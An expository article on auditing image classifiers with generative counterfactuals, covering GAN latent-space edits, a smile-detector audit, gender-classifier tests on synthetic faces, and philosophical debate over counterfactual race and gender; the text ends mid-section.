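# Auditing image classifiers with generative counterfactuals built from latent edits

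## How an edited image can test a classifier

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label, such as "smiling" or "cat", or a score between 0 and 1 for how well a label fits. Engineers train it on labelled examples, and nobody writes down the rule it learns. A smile classifier may depend on the shape of the mouth, but it may also depend on beards or lipstick if these were more or less common among smiling people in the training photographs.

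To audit a classifier with generative counterfactuals, an auditor takes an image, uses a second model to produce a version that differs in one visible attribute, called a counterfactual image, and compares the classifier's scores for the two. The second model is a generator, which turns lists of numbers into images, and the auditor makes the change by altering those numbers instead of the pixels. Most of the founding audits date from 2019 to 2023 and use generative adversarial networks, or GANs. Diffusion models, which produce an image by removing noise step by step, have since become a major alternative, as *FiRe* (2026) notes in its review of earlier methods, but the reasoning behind the test is the same for both.

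### Why collected photographs leave the question open

The auditor wants to know whether the classifier's output would change if only one attribute of the image changed. For example, in *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias*, Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues (2019) ask whether a smile classifier would still detect the smile if the same person had longer hair.

The more common kind of audit is observational. Auditors collect photographs, sort the people in them into groups, and compare the classifier's error rates. In *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) illustrate the problem with this method using the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, a set of portraits from the websites of six national parliaments in Scandinavia and Africa. In a 2017 test on these portraits, three commercial gender classifiers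 made significantly more errors on dark-skinned women than on other groups. But almost none of the light-skinned women in the portraits have short hair, so the comparison can't separate the effect of skin colour from that of hair length.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a classifier ignores skin colour but mistakes 20% of short-haired women and 2% of long-haired women for men. If half of the dark-skinned women in a collection have short hair and none of the light-skinned women do, the error rates are 11% and 2%, and skin colour looks like the cause. The gap is real for the women in that collection, but it would change in a population with other hairstyles. It would also lead an engineer to look for more pictures of dark-skinned women when the training set needs more short-haired women. Comparing only short-haired women would show whether skin colour is the cause, but the benchmark has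 hardly any light-skinned women with short hair.

Investigators in medicine and the social sciences handle this problem by experiment, setting one attribute and holding everything else fixed. They want to estimate the average treatment effect, which is the average change in an outcome when only that attribute changes. Photographs alone cannot supply it, because each person appears in them with one skin tone and one haircut. An edited image can show the same person with a different one. Generators remove most of the labour of making these edits. An earlier group changed skin colour by altering photographs of real faces but, Balakrishnan and colleagues report, found the method too laborious to extend to hair length.

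### The generator and its latent spaces

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) introduced the GAN in *Generative Adversarial Nets*. Two networks train side by side. The generator G takes a list of random numbers z and outputs an image. The discriminator D takes an image and outputs the probability that it came from the training photographs and not from G. Training alternates: a few steps adjust D to separate real images from generated ones, then a step adjusts G so that D rates its images as more probably real. The inventors compared the pair to counterfeiters and police. In symbols, the two networks pull one quantity in opposite directions:

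$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

In theory, if the networks have unlimited capacity, the process ends when G's images have the same distribution as the training photographs and D outputs ½ for every image. After that, the auditor needs only G. However, a generator that matches this distribution also reproduces the correlations between attributes in the photographs, and the auditor needs to vary those attributes independently.

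The list z is a latent code, and the set of all such lists is the input noise space, Z. In StyleGAN, the generator family used in many of the audits, Z has 512 dimensions and codes are drawn from a bell-shaped (normal) distribution. Karras, Laine and Aila (2018), in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks*, explain why Z is hard to edit in. Random draws from Z have to produce each combination of attributes about as often as it appears in the training set. If the training set has no long-haired men, no region of Z should produce them, so the map from codes to images has to curve to exclude that combination. Moving in a straight line towards longer hair then changes other features too.

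StyleGAN therefore puts an eight-layer mapping network in front of the image-making layers. This network converts z into a second code w, in an intermediate space W that also has 512 dimensions. The distribution of w is not fixed in advance, so training can undo much of the bending. To check this, Karras and colleagues fitted a flat boundary for each of 40 attributes and measured how much uncertainty about the attribute remained after learning which side a code was on. Their combined score, where lower is better, was 10.78 in the Z of a traditional generator and 3.79 in the W of StyleGAN.

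Each layer of the generator converts w into its own style numbers, which control the strength of that layer's feature channels. Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020), in *StyleSpace Analysis*, studied the space of all these numbers in StyleGAN2 and called it StyleSpace. They drew 500,000 random codes, ran attribute classifiers on the resulting faces, and computed two scores, disentanglement and completeness, each with a maximum of 1. Disentanglement is high when each coordinate carries at most one attribute, and completeness is high when each attribute depends on at most one coordinate.

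| Space | Dimensions | Disentanglement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z (input noise) | 512 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| W (intermediate) | 512 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| StyleSpace | 9,088 | 0.75 | 0.87 |

Single StyleSpace coordinates can be remarkably specific. Around the ear, separate ones control whether the ear shows, what shape it has and whether it wears an earring. A coordinate of W, by contrast, feeds every style number in a layer at once, which is how Wu and colleagues account for its tendency to change several things together. (The vocabulary is a trap here: Balakrishnan and colleagues write "style space" when they mean W.)

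### Finding the direction for one attribute

To lengthen a person's hair in an image, the auditor has to know which direction in the latent space corresponds to longer hair. The standard method for finding it starts with a set of labeled latent codes.

Researchers have collected those labels in different ways. Denton and colleagues started with CelebA, a public set of celebrity photographs that annotators had marked for 40 yes-or-no attributes, and trained an encoder to estimate a code for each photograph, which is a simple form of GAN inversion. Shen, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing*, scored 500,000 generated faces with an automatic attribute predictor and took the 10,000 highest and 10,000 lowest for each attribute. Balakrishnan and colleagues generated 5,000 faces and paid people to label them. They mostly avoided automatic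 labels because a predictor's errors, such as treating short hair as a sign of masculinity, would carry over to the direction and then to the audit.

Next comes a linear model that predicts the label from the code. For a yes-or-no attribute this is a linear classifier, often a support vector machine, which places a flat boundary between the two sets of codes. For a graded attribute such as age or skin tone, Balakrishnan and colleagues used ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large coefficients. Either way the result is a hyperplane, the many-dimensional version of a flat sheet, and the attribute direction d is its normal: the unit-length arrow at right angles to the sheet. Starting from an image G(z), the edited image is

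$$G(z + \lambda d)$$

with λ as the size of the step. A positive λ adds the attribute and a negative one removes it. Because the step can take any size, a yes-or-no label still produces a gradual change, such as a face that ages little by little.

Shen and colleagues tested whether a flat boundary could separate faces by attribute, using five attributes in the Z space of an older generator. Each boundary was right for at least 95.6% of faces with clear-cut labels. Over all random faces, accuracy ranged from 90.3% for head pose down to 75.3% for age, so the boundary is only a rough guide for the many faces between the clear-cut cases. If an edit moves too far from the starting point, the picture also stops resembling the same person.

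The more serious difficulty is that directions overlap. In the same generator, the cosine of the angle between the age and gender directions was 0.49, where 0 would mean they were independent. Since both directions have unit length, a step of size λ towards "older" also moves the code 0.49λ towards "male". The cosine between the gender and eyeglasses directions was 0.52. Smiling was nearly independent of everything else, with no cosine above 0.10 in absolute value, so this problem is smaller when auditing a smile classifier. Shen and colleagues trace the large overlaps partly to the training photographs, in which older men wear glasses more often. This overlap, called entanglement, reintroduces the correlations found in collected photographs.

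In StyleSpace, the auditor can often edit an attribute by changing a single coordinate, without using a boundary. To find that coordinate, Wu and colleagues take 10 to 30 example images with the attribute and compare their coordinates with the average over all generated images. A coordinate that is consistently far from its average across the examples probably controls the attribute.

### Measuring the change

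Write f for the classifier under audit, with scores between 0 and 1. Denton and colleagues apply the same edit to many random codes and average the difference. They call the result score sensitivity:

$$S = \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[f(G(z + d)) - f(G(z))\big]$$

Here d includes the size of the step. A yes-or-no decision also needs a threshold, and the flip rate is the share of images whose scores the edit moves across that threshold. In the following example, which uses invented scores, a smile classifier with a threshold of 0.5 is applied to three faces before and after an edit that lengthens the hair.

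| Invented face | Score before | Score after | Change | Flips at 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.62 | −0.08 | no |
| B | 0.40 | 0.36 | −0.04 | no |
| C | 0.55 | 0.49 | −0.06 | yes |

The mean change in score is −0.06, and the label flips for one of the three faces. Face C loses its "smiling" label because its score started near the threshold. Face A's score changes the most, but its label stays the same. A flip rate therefore depends on both the classifier and how many borderline images the auditor includes.

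Signed measures can hide changes that cancel out. If a fourth invented face goes from 0.48 to 0.52, two of the four faces now flip, in opposite directions. The flip rate is 50%, but flips into "smiling" minus flips out of it is zero. Denton and colleagues' classification sensitivity is signed in this way, though they also count the two kinds of flip separately. Score sensitivity has the same weakness. They write that it will be near zero only if the edit doesn't affect the classifier, but it is also zero when the classifier raises some scores and lowers others by equal amounts. The mean absolute change, which they mention in a footnote, would detect these changes. It would not show whether scores consistently move in one direction, which is usually what an auditor of bias wants to know.

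A low flip rate also doesn't guarantee similar error rates across groups. Jung, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, measured both for classifiers that detect blond hair. They edited sex-related facial features with InstructPix2Pix, a diffusion model that follows written instructions, and human annotators kept 230 of the 720 edited pairs. An ordinary classifier changed its answer on 10.26% of the pairs. Training that penalised different outputs for the two images in a pair reduced this to 2.53%. But the gap between men and women on the original test photographs rose from 47.10 to 51.01 percentage points. This gap is the largest difference in how often men and women with the same true label got a given prediction.

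The likely cause is hair length, which the edits were not meant to change. When Jung and colleagues edited hair length, the retrained classifier flipped on 20.37% of images, compared with 15.27% for the ordinary one. It had lost one shortcut and apparently relied more on another that also differs between men and women. They also prove that if a classifier never responds to the edited attribute, its sensitivity to correlated attributes such as hair length sets an upper limit on its group gap. A third classifier, trained to rely less on hair length, had a flip rate of 4.44% on the sex edits and a gap of 13.23 points. The flip rate and the group gap can therefore improve together, but an auditor who edits only one attribute cannot tell whether they have.

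### What a measured change can mean

The mean change of −0.06 may arise because the classifier gives lower smile scores to people with long hair. Or the edit that lengthened the hair may also have closed the lips a little, and the classifier responded correctly to the lips. The mean change alone cannot distinguish these explanations. Denton and colleagues set out both when they define score sensitivity, and a similar problem occurred with their own generator, where moving along the heavy-makeup direction often changed the style or colour of the hair as well. An unintended change that accounts for some or all of the measured effect is a generator confound. It can make a classifier appear to have a fault it lacks, or hide a real fault if the side effect pushes the score up while the attribute pushes it down. Human checks of the edited images and statistical adjustment both help.

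Even a clean effect is not necessarily a fault. A smile classifier should respond to the shape of the mouth, for example. Before interpreting a measured effect of age, the auditor has to judge whether the classifier should respond to age at all.

All of this assumes that the auditor has named the attribute in advance. Denton and colleagues deliberately edit images along known, meaningful attributes rather than search for whatever disturbs the classifier most. This leaves untested any attribute that nobody thought of, and with leaves or retinal scans the auditor may not even know what the candidates are. *Explaining in Style* (2021) presents StylEx, a system that tries the StyleSpace coordinates one by one and keeps those that move the classifier's output most. People then look at the pictures to work out what each coordinate does. This kind of search can find a dependence that no one suspected,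 but it selects for large effects whatever their source, so a coordinate with a strong side effect has a good chance of ranking near the top.

### Counterfactuals and adversarial examples

People also attack classifiers by searching for changes to an image that alter the output. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues found that a barely perceptible change to an image, found by maximising the network's error, could make the network misclassify it. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy gave a quick way to produce such adversarial examples, which networks often misclassify with high confidence.

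On paper, a counterfactual and an adversarial example look like the same thing. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, shows that one optimisation problem can produce both. Given an image x, find the image x′ that minimises

$$d(x, x') + \lambda\, d'(f(x'), y_{\text{des}})$$

where d and d′ are now distances and λ a trade-off: stay close to x, and bring the output close to a desired one. Browne and Swift, in *Semantics and explanation* (2020), conclude that the two are formally equivalent and differ only in whether the change means anything to a person. Freiesleben answers with a classifier that is always right. One can still ask it for the nearest image to a handwritten 3 that it labels 9, and the answer will be a genuine 9. But no image fools it, so it has counterfactuals and no adversarial examples. Misclassification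 must belong to the definition of an adversarial example and not to that of a counterfactual. A lesser difference is that a counterfactual has to be the closest such image, while an attacker can settle for one that is close enough.

The argument about definitions seems right, but an image edited for an audit can still be an adversarial example. If longer hair changes the classifier's output from "smiling" to "not smiling" while the mouth stays the same, the classifier is wrong about the edited image, and if the edit is small enough, that image meets Freiesleben's definition of an adversarial example. It usually won't meet the definition of a counterfactual, which requires the smallest change that flips the output, because an auditor who names the attribute in advance sets the direction and size of the edit before testing it and records the result whether or not the output flips. The useful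 differences from adversarial examples are therefore practical ones. The auditor chooses the edit without consulting the classifier, and a person can see and name the change. *Explaining in Style* rejects adversarial examples as explanations on the second ground, because people usually cannot interpret them.

The generator helps by keeping the edited images close to plausible photographs, which rules out most pixel-level tricks for fooling the classifier. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025) describes several methods that use generative models this way, and gives the example of a classifier that switches from "blond" to "not blond" when the hair darkens or when a beard appears. The beard matters to an auditor because it suggests that the classifier relies on something other than hair color.

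Some recent work deliberately gives up part of this protection. *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025) uses adversarial images as attribute-specific counterfactuals for reducing bias, because a generator can introduce biases of its own. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) drops clinical realism as a requirement for auditing, on the grounds that the auditor is studying the classifier's decision, not the disease. Dropping realism is reasonable for mapping where a decision changes, but unrealistic images are weaker evidence of how the classifier will behave on patients' scans, which are all realistic.

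## A smile detector tested by changing age, makeup and beards

*Detecting Bias with Generative Counterfactual Face Attribute Augmentation* (Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2019) audited a classifier that detects whether a face is smiling. The paper was later revised and retitled *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias*. The researchers chose smiles because a smile detector has many benign uses, such as picking pictures out of a stream of images, and few harmful ones.

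The classifier was a convolutional neural network trained on 128×128-pixel photographs from CelebA. A score of 0.5 or more counted as a smile. It classified about 89.3% of the photographs correctly, but labeled 14.4% of unsmiling faces as smiling and 6.9% of smiling faces as unsmiling. The generator was a progressive GAN, which is trained first on very small images and then on larger ones. It was also trained on CelebA at the same resolution, and its latent codes had 128 numbers each.

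To train the encoder E that estimated codes for the labelled photographs, the auditors drew a code z, generated the face, and penalised the encoder for the distance between its guess and the true code:

$$\min_E \; \mathbb{E}_{z}\,\lVert z - E(G(z)) \rVert_2^2$$

The encoder was trained only on generated faces, so its estimates of the codes for real faces are rough. This matters less because the audit starts from random codes, and the generator produces both the "before" and "after" images. Encoder errors can tilt an attribute direction, but they can't create a mismatch between the two images in a pair.

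For each attribute, the auditors took 800 codes from photographs with the label and 800 from photographs without it. They fitted a linear boundary on 80% of these codes and tested it on the rest. Smiling is strongly correlated with several other labels in CelebA. If more of the faces with makeup than without it had been smiling, editing along the makeup direction would also have changed the smile, and the classifier would have been right to respond. To prevent this, the auditors used the same proportion of smiling faces in both sets and balanced the "Male" label as well.

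Each edit changed the face modestly, moving its code by a step of length 1. If the code's 128 numbers each have the usual variance of one, a typical code lies about 11 units from the origin (the square root of 128), and the edit shifts it by one standard deviation in a single direction.

### Which edits moved the label

The study's two flip rates are the share of "not smiling" faces that gain the smile label and the share of "smiling" faces that lose it.

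| Edit towards | Not smiling to smiling | Smiling to not smiling |
|---|---|---|
| Lipstick | 16.3% | 1.7% |
| Heavy makeup | 12.4% | 1.6% |
| No beard | 11.8% | 0.8% |
| Young | 2.6% | 7.0% |
| Five-o'clock shadow | 2.2% | 11.8% |
| Goatee | 0.9% | 12.4% |

Lipstick had the largest effect. If half of the generated faces had initially been labelled "smiling" (a made-up figure for illustration), the lipstick edit would have changed 9% of all labels and raised the share labelled "smiling" by 7.3 percentage points. Facial hair reduced that share. Making faces younger also removed "smiling" labels, though less often, perhaps because smiling and ageing both crease the skin around the eyes and mouth.

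An erratic classifier might change its answer after any small change to a face. To check for this, the auditors took pairs of generated faces that the classifier labeled as smiling, picked random points on the straight line between their latent codes, and generated faces from those points. The classifier labeled 98% of the new faces as smiling, and the same test on unsmiling faces gave the same result. A flat boundary in the latent space would have given 100%, because a line between two points on the same side of a flat boundary never crosses it. The classifier's score also rose or fell almost in proportion to the size of the edit, as expected with a nearly flat boundary. The lopsided flip rates are also evidence against erratic behavior, since an erratic classifier would have flipped many faces in both directions. These results do not rule out the possibility that the edits also changed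 the mouth.

The revised version adds an analysis of only the borderline faces, which the classifier had scored between 0.3 and 0.7. One should expect more flips among these faces.

Error rates on real photographs partly support the results from the edits. On unsmiling faces, the classifier wrongly detected a smile 19.0% of the time with heavy makeup and 12.3% without makeup. It missed 4.1% of smiles on faces with heavy makeup and 9.8% on faces without. On faces with goatees, it detected false smiles less often than on faces without them (10.5% against 14.7%) and missed real smiles more often (13.0% against 6.7%). Lipstick, stubble and beards fit the same pattern. Comparing only overall accuracy would hide nearly all of these differences because the two kinds of error offset each other. For example, accuracy was 88.6% with a goatee and 89.4% without.

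Age is the exception, because the photographs show no clear sign of the shift towards "not smiling" that the edits produced. Instead, the classifier made fewer errors of both kinds on young faces. Older faces may be harder to classify, which would mask the effect, or the age edit may have had a side effect. I would not put too much weight on the agreement for the other attributes either.

The classifier and the generator learned from the same celebrity photographs, so a correlation in that data, such as one between makeup and broad smiles, could have affected both.

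### What else changed in the pictures

Denton and colleagues themselves inspected the edited faces. Along most directions, including youth, blond hair, stubble and makeup, the mouth looked nearly identical before and after the edit. Along the "high cheekbones" direction the mouth changed a great deal, so they concluded that the result for that direction can't be used to judge bias.

That failure occurred even though they had balanced smiling across the two sets. This can happen because a yes-or-no label doesn't record how broad a smile is. Smiling lifts the cheeks, so among faces labelled "smiling", those with high cheekbones may have broader smiles. The same thing could happen less visibly with makeup or lipstick.

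Besides affecting the hair, the makeup edit sometimes removed a beard. The six rows of the table are therefore not independent, and the similar rates for makeup (12.4%) and beard removal (11.8%) may partly reflect the same change. Most of these edits also alter the area around the mouth. Lipstick sharpens the outline of the lips, and a beard obscures it. A classifier that relies on that outline could respond to both without having learned to associate smiling with women, and the flip rates can't distinguish between these two explanations.

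The revised version warns against treating the side effects as information about how attributes depend on one another. A GAN learns which features appear together, but its training doesn't distinguish causal links, such as ageing turning hair grey, from mere correlations, such as that between wearing makeup and having no beard. *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers* (2020) sets a stricter standard, requiring a structural causal model of the attributes for a counterfactual image to be valid. Such a model is a set of equations that give each attribute's value in terms of its causes. The smile audit doesn't have one. Its edits follow correlations in CelebA, so they don't show what a particular person would look like at another age.

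The revised version also proposes a measure called perception sensitivity, which the auditors did not carry out. Human raters would judge the edited and unedited faces, and the auditor would measure how far the edit shifted their judgments. If h is the share of raters who see a smile, one way to write it is

$$S_h = \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[h(G(z+d)) - h(G(z))\big]$$

If the lipstick edit raises the classifier's average score but doesn't change the raters' judgments, the classifier depends on something that people ignore. If the raters' judgments shift too, the edit may have changed the mouth, or people may see more of a smile on a face with lipstick. The raters' answers alone would not show which. Balakrishnan and colleagues later collected human judgments of edited faces on a large scale in their work on gender classifiers.

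### The label nobody edited

CelebA labels every face as "Male" or not, but Denton and colleagues decided against editing faces along that label. The label treats gender as binary and visible, and they could not tell whether the annotators had meant gender or sex. Hollywood photographs also show a narrow range of gender expression, so the edit would have changed several features that people conventionally associate with men or women. The researchers feared that publishing such pictures, even with a careful discussion, would reinforce the idea that men and women ought to look a certain way. They advise editing only attributes that are mostly objective.

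They still used the label to balance samples and break down errors. The classifier missed 11.2% of smiles on faces marked male and 5.0% on the rest. The results of their edits fit this difference. The classifier removed smile labels when they added stubble or goatees, and added smile labels when they applied lipstick or makeup or shaved the face. Most readers will draw a conclusion about gender from these results, even though they did not edit gender.

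Denton and colleagues knew of the argument that race and gender are not things an experimenter can switch. They answer that they manipulate visible characteristics, which may correlate with a social group but "neither constitute nor are determined by the group". Critics who make that argument would dispute the claim that these characteristics do not constitute the group.

### Why race and gender may not be separable features

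One of those critics, Kohler-Hausmann (2019), argues in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* that discrimination is a thick ethical concept, meaning that the word both describes and evaluates an action. She concludes that showing an outcome would have changed with someone's race is not enough to detect discrimination. Detecting it also requires an account of the social practices that make up the category of race, and a moral theory of fair treatment given those practices.

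Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got To Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, turn this into an objection to causal models. An intervention in such a model fixes one variable and leaves every other mechanism as it was. This requires modularity, meaning that each mechanism can change without altering the rest. Their example is a diagram in which being Catholic causes people to attend Sunday Mass and to believe in papal infallibility. If an intervention made all Catholics attend a Saturday service at a temple instead, modularity would require "Catholic" to keep its meaning and all its other effects. But Mass is part of what constitutes Catholicism, just as hydrogen atoms are part of what constitutes water, so removing it changes what Catholicism is.

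They argue that sex works the same way, and compare it with earlobes. An admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes is being irrational and perhaps unkind, but nobody would equate this with sex discrimination, because attached earlobes have no social meaning. If people were steered towards particular careers because of their earlobes, the rejection would become a different sort of wrong. A category becomes a matter for discrimination law because of the practices around it, and a model that detaches the category from those practices leaves out the reason for concern.

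If that is right, norms about who wears makeup are part of gender, and the smile audit edited part of gender. The argument is more convincing about what makes discrimination wrong than about what experiments can detect. A reader can accept that earlobes and sex differ morally and still want to know whether an admissions officer responds to either.

Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021) extend this point to algorithms in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*. To evaluate the claim that Nora would have got a loan had she not been Latina, one has to hold some facts fixed, and which ones depends on what being Latina consists of. Racial sceptics hold that races don't exist, which leaves nothing to vary. Social constructivists keep the concept of race to fight injustice, and arguably can't vary it apart from that purpose. Race would be easy to vary if it were a set of biological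 traits, but Kasirzadeh and Smart regard that view as scientifically outdated. They still allow counterfactuals, but ask designers to state which account of the category they have adopted, why, and what they are holding fixed.

### The reply that only perception changes

A synthetic face seems to avoid much of this. Balakrishnan and colleagues point out that it depicts no real person, so it has no gender or ethnicity for an edit to change. Observers can only report the gender or ethnicity they perceive, just as people call Michelangelo's *David* male although it is a block of marble. They define the "gender" that a face-analysis system computes as its prediction of what a casual observer would report.

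This does remove the difficulty of imagining how a woman's life would have gone had she been a man, because a generated face has no past. Kasirzadeh and Smart reject an earlier version of the reply, arguing that people do not agree on a perception of race and that one must first say what race is. That seems too quick, because an auditor can measure what observers report, and how much they disagree, without a theory of race.

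Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, gives a more careful defence. He considers experiments in which researchers send employers matched résumés with stereotypically Black or white names. The researchers change the name, which matters only because employers treat it as a signal of race. Let C be the category, S the signal and Y the outcome. If S normally takes the value s when C is c, and s′ when C is c′, the experimenter changes S from s to s′ without changing C, and observes Y.

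Weinberger tests this on Kohler-Hausmann's imaginary society, in which Royals wear purple capes and everyone else steps off the sidewalk for them. Kohler-Hausmann argued that an anthropologist who studied the effect of capes on pedestrians would miss the social hierarchy. Weinberger agrees that putting a cape on a commoner would not explain the hierarchy, but argues that it would still be a good test of whether people on that sidewalk treat Royals differently. So an experiment can detect the effects of race even if race is socially constructed.

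Weinberger also concedes that the method fails when the list of signals is open-ended, because the causal question then no longer has a clear meaning. After the first presidential debate of 2016, academics commissioned a play in which actors of the opposite gender reproduced Clinton's and Trump's words and gestures. Many in the audience disliked the male "Clinton" more than the original, and some wondered why he smiled so much. A fair comparison might have had him smile less, but then other gestures would need adjusting too, with no obvious place to stop.

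The example poses a problem for anyone auditing a smile detector. "The same smile" on a man and a woman could mean the same mouth shape or the same amount of smiling as seen by observers, and these may differ.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, generalize this difficulty. They imagine a society that believes in witches, where a researcher shows people a woman moving her lips and waving a stick, either with or without a pointed hat and warts. Those who see the hat see a witch casting a spell with a wand, and the others see a woman talking to herself and moving a branch. They also cite experiments in which people were more likely to describe a push as violent when the person pushing was Black, and in which high-status clothing made observers more likely to classify someone as white. Giving two people identical files therefore does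 not make them identical to the reader. Someone still has to make a moral decision about which similarities entitle people to equal treatment.

The objection concerns prosecutors and other people whose background beliefs affect how they interpret everything they read. A smile classifier turns pixels into a number, and the auditor has both images, so the narrow finding that a given edit flips a given share of labels still holds. But the objection applies again to the training labels, because people supplied them. If CelebA's annotators saw smiles more readily on faces with makeup, the classifier has learned their perception accurately. Perception sensitivity could show that raters share this tendency, but the auditor would still have to decide whether the raters' judgment or the shape of the mouth determines the correct label.

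In *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025) think that neither the perception reply nor Weinberger's signals adequately solve the modularity problem. They place race and the features that constitute it in two separate models, one more abstract than the other. They give the example of a bird trained to peck at red things. Crimson and scarlet are both ways of being red, so it makes no sense to change an object from red to blue while keeping it crimson, but nobody concludes from this that redness has no effect on the bird. They use a mapping called an alignment to specify which detailed features count as which category. An alignment is causally consistent if all detailed changes that amount to the same change of category have the same effect.

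By this reasoning, if lipstick, heavy makeup and removing a beard all make a face look more feminine, they should affect the classifier similarly. In the smile audit they turned 16.3%, 12.4% and 11.8% of unsmiling faces into smiling ones, respectively. These rates are fairly close, but the edits overlap, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be. This check doesn't determine the alignment, which the auditor still has to choose. Mossé and colleagues accept that the choice involves moral judgment and can change the verdict on whether discrimination has occurred. An auditor who counts only the shape of the face as gender would leave lipstick out of the edit and might find nothing wrong with this classifier.

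## Gender classifiers tested with matched synthetic faces

Denton and colleagues decided against editing faces along a gender label. A year later, Balakrishnan and colleagues edited perceived gender, skin tone and hair length, and paid people to report what they saw in each resulting picture. They were auditing classifiers that predict gender from a face, and wanted to know why these make so many mistakes about dark-skinned women.

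### The errors on the parliament portraits

The best-known evidence of those mistakes comes from *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018). The researchers assembled the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, countries they chose because so many of their legislators are women. A dermatologist gave each face one of the six Fitzpatrick skin types, a scale doctors use to judge skin cancer risk. Types I to III counted as lighter and IV to VI as darker. In April and May 2017, the researchers ran the portraits through gender classifiers sold by Microsoft, Face++ and IBM. The table gives the share of each group that the classifiers got wrong.

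| Classifier | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Picture quality might have explained this, because the European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones. So Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the count on the South African portraits alone, which were of good and consistent quality. The three classifiers misclassified between 23.8% and 36.0% of the darker women and none of the lighter women, although there were only about 27 lighter women.

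They did not conclude that skin colour was the cause. They wrote that darker skin might go together with facial geometries or ways of presenting gender that were rare in the training data. Balakrishnan and colleagues credit them with a bolder conjecture, that the classifiers' performance changes when only skin colour and gender change. The synthetic faces test this conjecture.

### Building a grid of matched faces

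The auditors call a grid of matched synthetic faces a transect. Each axis varies one attribute, and the rest of the face should stay the same.

They began with StyleGAN2, trained on a large set of Flickr photographs, and generated 5,000 random faces. Five people rated each face on gender, facial hair, skin colour, age, makeup, smiling, hair length and how fake it looked. From the ratings the auditors fitted one hyperplane per attribute in the intermediate space W. For a code w, the hyperplane of attribute k yields a signed number, the decision value:

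$$s_k(w) = n_k \cdot w + b_k$$

Here n_k is the unit attribute direction and b_k is an offset. The value is zero on the hair-length plane, increases as the code moves into the long-haired side, and is negative on the other side.

Next they needed a neutral starting point for each grid. They drew a random code and projected it onto the intersection of the planes for skin tone, hair length and gender. Subtracting s_k(w) n_k from w projects it onto a single plane, where the decision value is zero. But projecting onto the second plane usually moves the code off the first, so the algorithm cycles through the planes until the code stops changing, which took fewer than 50 rounds. The resulting face has an intermediate skin tone, hair length and gender, while its other features still come from the random draw. The three constraints leave 509 of the 512 dimensions free, so the faces can still vary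 widely.

From that point the auditors moved the code to two decision values per attribute: −1.5 and 1.7 for skin tone, −0.5 and 0 for hair length, and −1.75 and 1.75 for gender. Combining these values gives eight faces. They found the settings by trial and error and used the same ones for every grid. Hair length ranges only from short to medium, so the audit provides little evidence about very long hair.

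Two of the auditors and a colleague later reused the procedure to build CausalFace, a set of faces described in *Social Perception of Faces in a Vision-Language Model* (2024). They turned each of 100 random faces into six, one for each combination of three races and two genders, and then varied other attributes such as age and lighting.

### Stopping one edit from causing another

The attribute directions are not perpendicular to each other, so shortening the hair with the raw directions also made faces look more masculine. To correct this, the auditors replace each direction n_k with a new one, v_k, that is perpendicular to the directions of all the other attributes. They call this orthogonalisation.

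Two invented vectors in a flat, two-dimensional space are enough to show it:

$$n_{\text{hair}} = (1,\ 0), \qquad n_{\text{gender}} = (0.6,\ 0.8)$$

Suppose that positive values mean longer hair and a more feminine face. The step (1, 0) raises the hair value by 1, but it also raises the gender value by 0.6. To prevent this, subtract from the hair direction the part that lies along the gender direction:

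$$v_{\text{hair}} = n_{\text{hair}} - 0.6\, n_{\text{gender}} = (0.64,\ -0.48)$$

The product of v_hair with n_gender is 0.384 − 0.384 = 0, so moving along v_hair doesn't change the gender value. It raises the hair value by only 0.64, so raising it by a full unit requires dividing v_hair by 0.64, which gives the step (1, −0.75). This step is 1.25 units long instead of 1. The correction adds this length, and it adds more when the two original directions overlap more. If their product were 0.9 instead of 0.6, the step would be 2.29 units long. A longer step is more likely to leave the region where the generator makes convincing faces.

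The pseudocode that Balakrishnan and colleagues published, run literally, is the Gram–Schmidt procedure. It makes each direction perpendicular to the ones before it in the list and leaves the first one unchanged, so the order matters to anyone reusing the method. If hair came first in the example, the hair direction would stay at (1, 0), and longer hair would still feminise the face. Only the gender direction would change, to (0, 0.8). In their sample pictures, hair edits no longer alter the apparent gender, so perhaps hair came later in their list, or the code they ran differed from the code they printed.

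Even a correct version keeps only the linear model's estimate of gender fixed. People may still see the face differently, so the auditors also had people rate the finished grids.

### From 8,000 images to 5,335

They made 1,000 grids containing 8,000 images, which brought the total to 13,000 with the first 5,000 faces. Each image received five ratings on each of eight scales, or 520,000 ratings altogether. At 1.2 cents each, the ratings cost about $6,200, and the work took about ten hours. The raters mostly agreed. On a scale from 0 to 1, the median spread among the five ratings of an image was close to 0.1 for most attributes, less than the distance between neighbouring answers.

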